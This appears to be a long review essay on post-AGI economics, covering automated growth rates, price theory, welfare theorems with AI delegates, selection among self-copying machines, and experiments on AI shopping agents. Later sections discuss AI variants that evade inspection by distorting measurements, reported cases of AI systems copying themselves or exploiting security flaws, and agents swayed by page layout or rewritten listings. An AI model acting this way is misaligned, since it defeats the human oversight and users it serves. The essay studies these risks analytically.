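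(1 − α) · A^m / s^m < A^h / s^h

the economy supports the most people when it has no machines at all. A/s is productivity per unit of upkeep. With α at 0.2, a machine must be more than 1.25 times as productive as a human, for the same upkeep, before it leaves anything extra for people.

If the machine is only 1.1 times as productive as a human, adding it to an economy of humans yields 0.88 units for every unit it uses, because it crowds the same land. Yet a firm that paid humans and machines only their upkeep would still choose the machine. In this range of productivity, each firm gains by replacing people, even though the economy can then support fewer people.

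Machines that are far more productive could support a larger human population, but only if people receive some of the output. Korinek says this depends on who controls resources. Machines could gain control through the market, by starting with an endowment or by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also gain it by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already take resources without permission. As remedies, Korinek suggests a guaranteed subsistence income, property rights reserved for humans, and efforts to steer technology.

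### How fast industry could copy itself

Estimating a growth rate for a real economy with von Neumann's model requires data on what each production process uses and makes. Government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, come close to this. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combined the American tables for 2017 with data on each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder found that physical output could double roughly every year if robots and AI did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed the same.

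His more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts with free labour and adds the costs one at a time. With factories running around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, the growth rates imply these doubling times:

| What the estimate includes | Years to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 |
| Plus robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.0 |
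| Plus delays in delivery and construction | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption by people | 2.2 |

Replacing the workers makes little difference because robots and data centres are a small part of what such an economy builds. Robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output, while machinery rises from about 1% to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. A cruder calculation for 18 rich countries, which ignores robot costs and delays, gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years after leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose data look unreliable.

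The American economy could not grow this fast at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, a rough measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double and then about two more to double again. People would not have to consume less in the meantime. If new factories came into use without delay, energy production would double in 2.4 years with consumption held at today's level, and in just under six years if people consumed 80% of output.

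In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach similar figures with simpler methods. Each year, American manufacturers add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years before any adjustments. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But nobody could build new factories that quickly at a reasonable cost, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the second estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten both to about a year or less because AI would reduce other costs, although elsewhere they say "a few years".

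*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots could double in months, and uses the breeding rate of fruit flies as a guide to how fast industry might eventually grow. It concedes that industry, unlike fruit flies, needs planning permission.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. Binder's recipes are averages from factories designed around human workers. He thinks his estimate is therefore too low, since robots could use better methods, which is plausible once the technology works. But the calculation assumes that machines can already do every necessary job, and it leaves open whether anyone would choose to reinvest on this scale. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview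 with Binder, remarked that Binder had shown that such an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* contains a result that bears directly on the old dispute about coal and iron. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible twenty years from now and one who wants as much electricity as possible should both spend most of that time building up machinery, metals and construction, then switch to what they want near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because the planners take the same fast road to different destinations. Producing coal and iron for the sake of coal and iron can therefore be a sensible first stage for someone who wants shoes. But for many years, nobody could tell from the factories' output whether shoes would follow.

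### Why anyone would keep accumulating

Standard growth theory assumes that the shoes do come. People save because they expect to consume more later, and a common formula for how fast their consumption grows is

g = (r − δ) / η

where r is the return on saving, δ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. Take the 20% return from the robot example, with δ at 2% and η at 1.5. Consumption then grows by 12% a year. For the stock of robots to grow at the same rate, the owner must reinvest 60% of the surplus and consume the other 40%.

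An economy can grow very fast with ordinary motives. Assuming such motives, Trammell and Korinek show that if robots keep getting better at building robots, saving will not normally fall enough to stop growth from accelerating. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services going to people. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

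According to this theory, an owner who never consumed anything would be making a mistake, because they would keep giving up consumption now for later consumption that never comes. The purpose claim is most convincing here. Machines can go on producing for other machines indefinitely only if someone or something wants that or is unable to stop it.

#### Owners who want wealth or power for itself

Some owners may simply want more, and Trammell argues that such people would end up with most of the wealth. Suppose one owner starts with 1% of the robots and reinvests everything, while everybody else consumes half their surplus. The first owner's robots grow by 20% a year and the others' by 10%. After about 53 years, the first owner has half of all the robots.

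In Patel's interview, Imas replied that preferences do not usually work like this. People get comfortable and then want to be admired, and the great industrialists bought things and built libraries. If most people had enough of what capital produces, the return on further investment would fall, and the rich would have more reason to spend. After they die, their heirs tend to squander the money or foundations spend it. Trammell called these events "dissipation shocks," and one could easily happen within 53 years.

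It would take much less time in an economy that grew as fast as Binder expects. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, doubling in about ten months. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. At those rates, the owner with 1% of the robots would have half of them in under twelve years, well within one person's career. Patel suggested that longer lives, or trusts that reliably kept accumulating, could also remove the heirs' influence. Imas accepted that with sufficient concentration a few unusual people might be enough, and said he had no answer to that.

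The owners could want ever more wealth without being misers. Trammell pointed out that people may want wealth for political or religious influence, and that rivals for influence can get into an arms race. A utilitarian who wanted to create as many happy beings as possible would also never have enough wealth.

Trammell said that one robot might turn into a hundred within a year, while the number of ballerinas stayed the same and robots became much cheaper in comparison. An owner who invested in robots in order to watch ballet would gain far less than the growth in robots suggests. This weakens the ordinary motive for investing, but not for someone who wants robots.

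If owners like these came to dominate, the purpose claim would still hold, as it does for the owner of the private palace, because the desire for more machines is also a human desire.

#### Rivals who cannot afford to stop

A November 2026 post by cousin_it on the forum LessWrong bases its model on competition. It names growth as the "ultimate good" that could replace human demand. In its scenario, an AI company with some land uses resources to make goods, sells them to other companies and acquires more territory. Many such companies compete militarily as well as economically. A few humans might run some of them and nobody might run the rest, but competition would make them all behave alike.

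cousin_it thinks this is the most likely future. People in it would resemble the native creatures in the video game Factorio, who live around the edges of huge automated factories. If a factory wants their water, they have nothing to offer that is worth as much to its owner, so they have to move.

Most of the early replies to the post agreed with it. One commenter expected robots to build yachts for billionaires, and another replied that they would build yachts for other robots. Imas's point in Patel's interview, about industrialists who turned to spending and libraries, is a better reply, although he was not responding to the post. A company's owners can take a dividend instead of buying more land. The post shows that an economy could run on growth alone, but its prediction holds only if competition ruins anyone who stops growing.

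Competition forces people to accumulate only when their safety or their access to resources depends on their relative size. In the robot example, the owners who consume half their surplus still have 2.6 times as many robots after ten years as they started with. A neighbour with 6.2 times its starting number does them no harm just by being richer, but it is dangerous if it can seize their robots or outbid them for land and energy that they need and do not own.

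War is the clearest case. Binder notes that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, including weapons. He therefore expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce. He also doubts a ban could hold, since any country that broke it would soon be far richer than the rest. This is a plausible guess about behaviour, but his growth model doesn't test it, because the model has a single planner and no rivals. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, but the rewards for cheating would be much larger here.

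Property rights also matter. The creatures in cousin_it's comparison have only twigs to sell. A person with a secure title to the lake could charge the factory for water and live well without competing with it. But *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that owning a business through shares is a convention that lasts only as long as people uphold it. Someone would likewise have to enforce the title to the lake against a neighbour with far more robots.

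An arms race can serve a human purpose if people build the weapons because they want to be safe. But they might get very little else from the economy, and each might prefer that everyone slow down. The claim that production serves a human purpose would then describe why they started building, but their preferences would have little influence on how much they built.

#### AI systems with goals of their own

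The last possibility contradicts the premise that robots want nothing, but it doesn't require them to have feelings. In Korinek's framework, an entity only has to behave as if it had preferences. A program that always spends its income on more computing power affects the demand for chips in the same way as a person who does the same because they love computers.

Patel argued that such behaviour could arise without any revolt by AI. Humans evolved certain drives because creatures with those drives left more descendants, and human preferences now determine what the world economy produces. Similarly, firms that contain AI systems would vary in how much they reinvest, and those that reinvest most would grow fastest and eventually make up most of the economy, even if nobody intended it. Imas said he saw no reason why a fully autonomous AI with its own interests would prefer to deal with humans.

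Selection works this way only if the firms keep what they earn. A herd of cattle also reproduces itself, but farmers take the surplus and decide which animals breed, so the herd has come to suit the farmers. Human owners could do the same if they could withdraw the profits and replace any AI manager that hoarded them. This would select for managers that paid out when told to. Patel's argument applies if owners cannot or do not want to do this, or if AI systems can own property themselves.

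It might be hard to tell from economic statistics which of these was happening. Patel's interview turned to self-copying spacecraft, an idea also named after von Neumann. Each probe would travel to a new star and use the material there to build more probes. Imas said that the way the probes appeared in GDP would depend entirely on the accounting rules. Trammell thought that labour's share of income, as economists usually count it, could still be high in a world where such probes were possible.

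## Models of whether prices still carry human preferences

People may still have money to spend after full automation, from shares, land or government payments, but their purchases will steer production only if they also influence producers who never sell to the public. Someone who buys a bicycle does not order the steel for it, and in a fully automated economy no human manager does either. Some mechanism has to turn demand for bicycles into demand for steel, and for the robots and electricity that make steel.

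### How shoppers can direct a steelworks

In 1939 the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed how prices can carry human preferences. He was developing a method of planning production for companies or governments, which later won him a Nobel Prize. His theorem describes an ideal plan, not how Soviet planners worked. In July 2026 McAllester applied the theorem to a fully automated economy.

McAllester describes the economy as a list of commodities and a list of processes. A process such as baking or smelting uses up some commodities and makes others in fixed proportions, and it can run faster or slower. Nature supplies a fixed amount of some commodities, such as land. What remains of commodity i for consumers is

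x_i = N_i + Σ_k z_k · (Out_ki − In_ki)

Here N_i is the natural supply of i, z_k is the speed of process k, and Out_ki and In_ki are the amounts of i that process k makes and uses when it runs at speed 1. No x_i can be negative, since industry cannot use more of anything than there is.

Consumers buy some commodities, while industry uses up others completely, as when every engine goes into a car. The goal is to make the total

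Σ_i p_i · x_i

as large as possible, where p_i is the price at which consumers buy exactly the amount on offer. McAllester calls this consumption weighted by price. Engines that nobody offers to the public have no consumer price, so they count for zero in the total.

Kantorovich's theorem gives steel a value even then, though it would seem to be worthless. An input's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would add to the final goal. Kantorovich proved that no small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a process made a profit at those prices, its output would be worth more than its inputs, so running it faster would add to the total. Slowing down a process that made a loss would also add to the total.

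Suppose an economy has 1,000 robot-hours a day. A loaf of bread and a unit of steel each take one robot-hour to make. A bicycle takes two units of steel and two robot-hours of assembly. If bread sells for $1, baking breaks even only when a robot-hour is worth $1, which makes a unit of steel worth $1 as well. A bicycle must then cost $4, with $2 for steel and $2 for assembly, which is the price of four loaves.

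Consumers spend $600 a day on 600 loaves of bread and $400 on 100 bicycles, which together take 1,000 robot-hours to make. Then cycling becomes fashionable, and they spend $600 on bicycles and $400 on bread. The shops have the same goods as before, so the price of a bicycle rises from $4 to $6 and the price of a loaf falls from $1 to 67 cents. A robot now earns 67 cents an hour by baking, but $1.50 for each of the four hours of work that go into a bicycle, including the two hours of steelmaking. Robots move from baking to bicycle production until the old prices return.

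| | Before | Just after tastes change | After robots move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Price of a bicycle | $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Robot-hours baking | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Robot-hours making steel | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Robot-hours assembling bicycles | 200 | 200 | 300 |

Consumer purchases could direct a fully automated economy, no matter how many layers of machinery lay between the shop and the mine. For example, they could raise steel production by half even if no consumer bought any steel.

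Competing firms could reach this result by chasing profits, and so could a single computer that calculated the shadow prices. McAllester finds it ironic that a Soviet planning theorem became an argument for free markets, but he treats the two arrangements as essentially equivalent. Consumers can therefore be in charge whether one AI system plans everything or millions of AI-run firms compete, but only if the system's goal is to produce what consumers will pay for. McAllester assumes that goal at the outset.

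Prices alone do not show what goal an economy serves. In the robot economy based on von Neumann's model, steel had a price even though it was used only to make more robots. An auditor who saw only the steelworks' accounts would find positive prices and balanced books whether the steel served people or only helped to make more robots.

#### Whose dollars count

McAllester acknowledges that rich people have more votes in such an economy, although poor people's needs are more pressing and perhaps deserve more weight. People in poor health also have different needs. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, then sets fairness aside to concentrate on the mathematics.

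The mathematics does not require a fair distribution. If one collector spent $600 on 150 bicycles while everybody else shared 400 loaves, the last column of the table would be the same and every process would still break even.

The bakery and the steelworks break even only after paying for robot time, so the whole $1,000 goes to the robots' owners. As in the economy of a hundred people, purchases would then reflect only the owners' preferences unless someone redistributed the money.

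#### What the theorem leaves open

Kantorovich's condition rules out only small improvements to a plan. McAllester notes that a plan could satisfy it and still be a saddle point or even a local minimum, the worst of all the plans close to it.

Setting some consumer prices to zero can also hide what people want. If nobody has ever offered engines to the public, a planner has no record of what hobbyists would pay for one. The human entrepreneurs Mises Wire describes would guess. An automated economy would need a way to try out new products, whether or not a human ran it.

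The example fixes the number of robots, so it leaves out the question of how much to invest. Consumers' purchases of bread and bicycles today do not show how many robots they want in ten years. Even if production responded perfectly to those purchases, savers and owners would still decide how many robots to build.

### When AI agents do the shopping

Economists usually think that markets serve buyers well because of the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) states that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. There must be a market for everything that matters to people, and prices must leave out no side effects, such as pollution. Buyers and sellers must also take prices as given, and everyone must always want a little more of something.

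The owners on Imas's island want no more fish or coconuts, which violates the last condition, so the market outcome there is inefficient as well as cruel.

An efficient outcome can still be cruel when owners do want more, as with the bicycle collector. The standard answer is the second welfare theorem, which holds that, under further assumptions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. In a companion paper of June 2026, also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier warns that this approach may fail once AI systems are more than tools. A government may not be able to transfer the right to make one's own decisions as it would a good, and an AI system that rewrites itself may have no stable preferences for a transfer to satisfy.

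#### Mistakes that move prices

Both theorems assume that people choose for themselves. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what happens when AI agents choose for them. These agents could make markets work better by comparing prices and researching products. But people cannot specify in advance what they would choose in every situation, so an agent will sometimes buy things its user would not have.

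Mistakes by AI agents that buy on people's behalf can cause two distortions. The user can get the wrong basket of goods, even if prices stay the same. The mistakes can also move prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. According to Hadfield and Koh, prices remain accurate if markets are so large that each buyer barely affects them, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

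The bicycle economy shows why it matters whether agents' errors are independent. Suppose a hundred people each want to spend $6 a day on bread and $4 on bicycles. If half their agents spend $1 too much on bicycles and half spend $1 too little, production does not change, although every user gets a slightly wrong basket. If all the agents spend $1 too much, perhaps because a bicycle marketplace has manipulated the model they run on, spending on bicycles rises from $400 to $500. The economy then produces 125 bicycles and only 500 loaves, and steelmaking takes 250 robot-hours instead of the 200 it would take if production followed people's own choices.

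Once the robots have moved, a bicycle costs $4 again. Nobody could find the mistake by looking at prices, because producers have adapted to it. The agents' errors seem unlikely to be independent if millions of people use agents built on the same few models, though experiments would have to measure how large the shared errors are.

Such errors can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between users' preferences and agents' choices lowers prices, which can leave consumers better off overall even after counting the agents' mistaken purchases.

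#### Perrier's conditions

Perrier sets out what would have to be true for the first welfare theorem to hold in an economy with AI delegates, systems that choose on behalf of a principal. The usual requirements about taking prices as given and wanting a little more remain. Perrier adds five others:

- Before trade begins, someone has settled which AI systems are tools or delegates and which have a welfare of their own that counts.
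- Every right that affects people's control over their own choices has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- Each delegate pursues its principal's interests, or faces a charge that leads it to choose what the principal would have chosen.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without either paying for the effect or being subject to rules that govern it.
- Prices reflect verified information about where a product comes from, who is liable for it, how good it is and whether the AI involved is aligned.

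For delegates, Perrier also derives a limit on the damage. Let W be what a basket of goods is worth to the principal and U the score the delegate gives it, measured on the same scale. The delegate's error is D = U − W. If the delegate picks basket a when basket b would have been best, it must have scored a at least as highly as b:

W(a) + D(a) ≥ W(b) + D(b)

Rearranging gives

W(b) − W(a) ≤ D(a) − D(b)

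so the principal's loss is at most twice the delegate's largest error. A delegate that never misjudges a basket by more than $5 can cost its user at most $10, by overrating its own choice by $5 and underrating the best one by $5. If it overrates every basket by the same amount, it does no harm at all. But this limit takes prices as given, so it covers the wrong basket and not the effect of many delegates' errors on prices.

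Perrier gives two more examples of failure. In the first, a firm sells a cheap AI service and also uses it to change what its customers want. The market for the service would clear, but its low price would hide what customers lost. In the second, AI systems produce such convincing certificates of authenticity that buyers can no longer tell real products from fakes. Real and fake products would then sell at the same price, as good and bad used cars do in George Akerlof's account of hidden quality.

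Perrier concedes that economists already know these kinds of market failure, and argues that AI makes them more common. That is reasonable, but the theorem is less reassuring than it may seem, because its condition on delegates comes close to assuming that they already buy what their principals want. If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, but it doesn't prove that the outcome is inefficient, so it is more useful for identifying which conditions to check than for predicting outcomes.

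Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on whose welfare counts. An outcome that is efficient when only humans count may be inefficient when some AI systems count too, and vice versa. In Korinek's economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines, prices might work perfectly by the machines' standards.

### Machines that make too many machines

Buyers may also know exactly what they want and have the money for it, but lack control over the machines that make it. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), people own all the firms and electricity and spend everything they earn on consumer goods. The machines have no preferences and follow their software.

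Hardware and electricity together produce output, which can become either new hardware or consumer goods. Production uses up the hardware, so each machine needs a replacement. The electricity supply is fixed. Ely and Szentes keep the production function general, but an example makes the results easier to follow. Let H machines with E units of electricity produce

4HE / (H + E)

units of output, and let there be 100 units of electricity. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces the machines and people consume the other 100 units, which is the most they can have. More machines would produce more output, but they would need even more replacements.

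Each machine's software has a parameter h. The machine turns its first h units of output into hardware and the rest into consumer goods. The best value is 1, at which each machine replaces itself once and makes one unit for consumers. Humans decide how much electricity each machine gets but cannot change its software.

The model also assumes that a machine loads its own software onto all the hardware it makes, and the rest of the argument depends on this assumption. Ely and Szentes give robots that build robots as a literal example and the use of AI to train new AI as one that already exists. Machines can reproduce without wanting to, as long as whatever controls production also determines what software the next machines will run. A copying error can then pass from one generation to the next, as a mutation does.

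Ely and Szentes test whether an equilibrium is stable by introducing a few machines with slightly different software. If these variants multiply faster than the ordinary machines, the equilibrium is unstable.

#### Transparent software

If buyers can read each machine's software, machines with different values of h can sell at different prices. Suppose a machine with h above 1 sells for nothing, while an ordinary one sells for the same price as a unit of consumer goods. If a firm runs a variant with h = 1.01 at full power, it makes 1.01 worthless machines and only 0.99 units of consumer goods. At the example's electricity price of 1, the firm loses 0.01 per round. It does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the variant dies out.

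Every equilibrium with transparent software is efficient, but only some are stable. If all machines had the same price, firms would have no reason to unplug the variants. Transparency makes protective prices possible but does not guarantee them.

#### Opaque software

If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell at one price and get the same amount of electricity. The variant makes 1.01 copies per generation while an ordinary machine makes one. After 1,000 generations, its descendants have multiplied by

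1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000

If one machine in a million was a variant at the start, variants would be as numerous as ordinary machines after about 1,390 generations. That is nearly 1,400 years if a generation lasts a year, but 27 years if it lasts a week.

The firm that owns a variant may not lose anything. If hardware and consumer goods sell for the same price, 1.01 units of hardware and 0.99 of consumer goods bring in as much as one unit of each. When hardware piles up, firms can switch some machines off, but they cannot tell which ones are variants. They therefore switch off both kinds at the same rate, and the variant's share still grows. A machine with h = 1.02 can later displace the variant in the same way, and so on.

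The process can stop only when machines make nothing but machines. In the example, 300 machines then share the 100 units of electricity and produce 300 units of output, all of it replacement hardware. This equilibrium is stable because each machine makes one unit, so no variant can make more than one copy of itself, however its software divides the output. The price of electricity is zero, so the people who own it earn nothing, and there are no consumer goods to buy.

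Ely and Szentes prove that this is the only stable equilibrium, but they do not trace the path to it or estimate how long it would take. Their test shows where the economy could settle if nobody changes the rules before then.

In the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh called this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. It is also a direct counterexample to the purpose claim, because production ends up serving no one even though the machines have no wants and people have both wants and property.

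#### Imperfect monitoring

Opacity is rarely total, since a buyer can at least observe what a machine does. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see a noisy measurement of how much hardware a machine's maker produced. The measurement is

S = true output of hardware + X

where the error X lies between −a and a. An ordinary machine makes one unit of hardware, so its measurement always falls between 1 − a and 1 + a. Anything above that range must come from a variant.

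The surprising result is that no value of a above zero is small enough to save human consumption. Even if buyers scrap every machine whose maker's measurement was too high, a variant's surviving copies per generation number

h · G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. A slightly larger h gives the variant a few more copies but also makes it a little more likely that a measurement exposes it. For tiny deviations, the extra copies matter more.

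Suppose errors range up to 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards the extremes. A variant with h = 1.01 leaves the normal range only if the error exceeds 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. On average, it has 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 surviving copies, still more than one. Halving the deviation halves the number of extra copies but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter.

Making monitoring ten times more accurate slows the fastest-spreading variants roughly a hundredfold. If the largest error is 0.01, buyers eliminate a variant that makes 1% too many copies, but one that makes 0.01% too many still spreads. It needs about 200,000 generations to multiply 21,000-fold, compared with about 2,000 for the 1% variant under the less accurate monitoring.

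The proof also requires a smooth distribution of errors, in which the largest errors are extremely rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, and buyers scrapped whatever fell outside that range, no variant could spread. A 1% variant, for example, would face a 5% risk of detection and leave only 0.96 surviving copies. So the slightest opacity ruins consumption in Ely and Szentes's model, but not under every imperfect monitor.

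### Whether people would keep control of the copying

In the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed an earlier draft for finally modeling some of these claims. He suggested three changes that might avoid the bleak result.

One option is to let costs rise as machines multiply, but this would help only if the added costs fell specifically on the extra copies. In the example, the fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines to 300, and that limit does nothing for consumers. Costs that rose equally for ordinary machines and variants would not help either, because variants would keep their relative advantage.

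Cowen also thought humans should have better options than destroying the variants they detect. People could offer contracts that make producing consumer goods pay better, provided the machines respond to rewards. The machines in this model follow a fixed rule and have nothing to gain from a contract. Contracts would better suit AI agents that pursue rewards, or the companies that supply the machines, which could be held liable for excess copies. Perrier's charge on delegates would work similarly.

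Finally, he suggested considering variants that multiply at the expense of other machines. If one kind of robot took electricity from another without changing the output of consumer goods, the mix of machines would change but people might not lose much. Nobody has yet shown that variants would usually be harmless in this way.

#### Dogs and potatoes

A deeper objection, which builds on the comparison with farmers and their cattle, is that the people who make AI systems also choose which ones to copy. Boudry and Friederich make this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had predicted that natural selection would make AI selfish. They do not discuss Ely and Szentes, but their argument applies to the assumption that machines copy their own software.

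Boudry and Friederich argue that developers' control over which AI systems to build, release or withdraw makes selfish AI unlikely, even in a competitive market. Airlines also compete fiercely, and flying has become safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish crashes. Developers' control resembles domestication, which biologists usually define as human control over a population's reproduction. Most house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since they choose their own mates, but many dog breeds became meek because breeders removed aggressive animals.

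The simplest way to domesticate Ely and Szentes's machines would be to install verified software from a master copy on each new machine. A variant might still make 1.01 machines instead of one, but those machines would not inherit its error. They would go back to making one each, so the 21,000-fold growth would never begin. This would work less well if each AI system designed its successor, because there would be no old master copy to reinstall.

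Breeders can succeed without understanding the inner workings of what they breed. Boudry and Friederich point out that for most of history breeders knew nothing about genes and judged plants and animals by their visible traits. This sometimes went wrong, as when a hidden gene made a new variety of potato poisonous, but on the whole breeders got what they wanted.

They did so partly by discarding some good animals too, which the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model have no reason to do. Those buyers trust any measurement that an ordinary machine could produce. In the earlier example, errors were at most 0.1 and became rarer towards the extremes. If an inspector scraps every machine whose maker's measurement exceeds 1.08, the inspector needlessly destroys 2% of the machines that ordinary ones make, but 4.5% of those that a 1% variant makes. The variant then has about 0.965 surviving copies for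 every 0.98 of an ordinary machine, so its share of the population shrinks. With this inspection, even very small deviations harm a variant more than they help it.

Consumers would lose about 2% of their goods from replacing the good machines, far less than they would lose without inspection. A private buyer would not accept that loss, because a machine with a high but normal measurement is almost certainly fine. The inspector would probably have to be a regulator, or an industry body that could make everyone follow the rule.

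Pedigrees would also help. Errors that hide one machine's behaviour average out over a family of 10,000, so a 1% excess would be easy to see. A family must grow large before it does much harm, and by then its record is much clearer.

#### When breeding fails

In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. As Boudry summarises the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), humans control reproduction in breeder scenarios, while in ecosystem scenarios selection occurs in open environments without human control. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels doubt that breeders' methods are safe enough. Boudry thinks today's systems are still firmly under breeders' control.

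Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and tests of that behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is a stronger objection than noisy measurement, because averaging over a family reveals a steady 1% excess but does little to detect a machine that behaves perfectly until an unusual situation arises.

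A variant that also distorted the measurements would escape both the inspector and the pedigree, and selection would favour it. In response to a similar worry, Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system needs selfish goals before it has a reason to deceive its breeders, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This argument does not apply to Ely and Szentes's machines, which have no goals. A copying error could increase h and lower the reported figure at the same time, just as a moth can have deceptive markings without knowing it.

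Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. The experiments show that some systems can reproduce outside human control, but not that they have established themselves anywhere.

Boudry narrows the disagreement in *What Does AI Want?* by accepting that people will probably understand less and less of how AI systems work. He also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, because millions of generations of selection could make them dangerous even if they wanted nothing.

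Müller and his colleagues go further and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". This would remove the assumption behind Ely and Szentes's result. It would also let whoever held the master copy set h for every machine in the economy, and shoppers could buy only what those machines had been set to make.

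## Experiments with AI agents that buy and sell for people

The AI agents that already shop and bargain for people take instructions in ordinary language, whereas the machines in Ely and Szentes's model follow a fixed rule. For example, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes Amazon's Buy for Me, which finds products on other merchants' sites and buys them on request. Researchers can therefore test by experiment the welfare theorems' assumption that an agent buys what its principal wants.

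### What an instruction leaves out

Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract, which always leaves gaps. An agent told to find a nice hotel in New York has to fill the gaps with whatever preferences it learned in training. The developer's training goals are incomplete too, so nobody can be sure what the agent is trying to achieve.

In *PriceBench* (2026), Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics gave 28 language models 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels and let them decide how to weigh price against quality. In one task, a three-star hotel cost $148 a night and had a guest rating of 8.0, while a four-star hotel cost $281 and had a rating of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. On the same set of tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

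Kireyev estimated how strongly each model's choices responded to price and to guest ratings. At a typical price of $250, the amount a model would pay for one more rating point is

(weight on rating / weight on price) × $250

For GPT-5.4, the weights are about 3.0 and 7.0, which gives $107. The figure is $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version. A company that moved its travel bookings to a cheaper model from the same family might therefore start paying for more expensive rooms without changing its instructions. More capable models chose more consistently, but they differed from each other in what they chose.

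A user can tell an AI agent that price matters, but tastes have many dimensions, and the agent's small errors in each add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. The clones can search through unlimited candidates but represent their users slightly wrongly. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves.

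### The order of the options

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues sent AI agents to a mock online shop. They shuffled the products' positions on the page, varied prices and ratings, and added badges at random, so they could tell what caused each choice. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices. All three favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as most users would want.

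The agents also responded to things that gave no information about the product. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being picked from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. The badge was assigned at random here, though on a real site it might carry some information. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances.

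When Allouah and colleagues then told the agents to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. Telling them to ignore a product's position on the page barely reduced its effect. Users could apparently change an agent's priorities more easily than its response to page layout, so whoever arranged the page kept some control over the purchase.

Sellers have some influence too. In another test, a second AI system rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

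#### Markets with agents on both sides

Microsoft researchers put agents on both sides of a simulated market. In the larger version of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), 100 agents shopped for invented customers among 300 invented businesses, which sold Mexican food or building work. The customers' requests included extras such as outdoor seating. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who wants it values it at $20 and gains $11 by buying it for $9. But if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $9.

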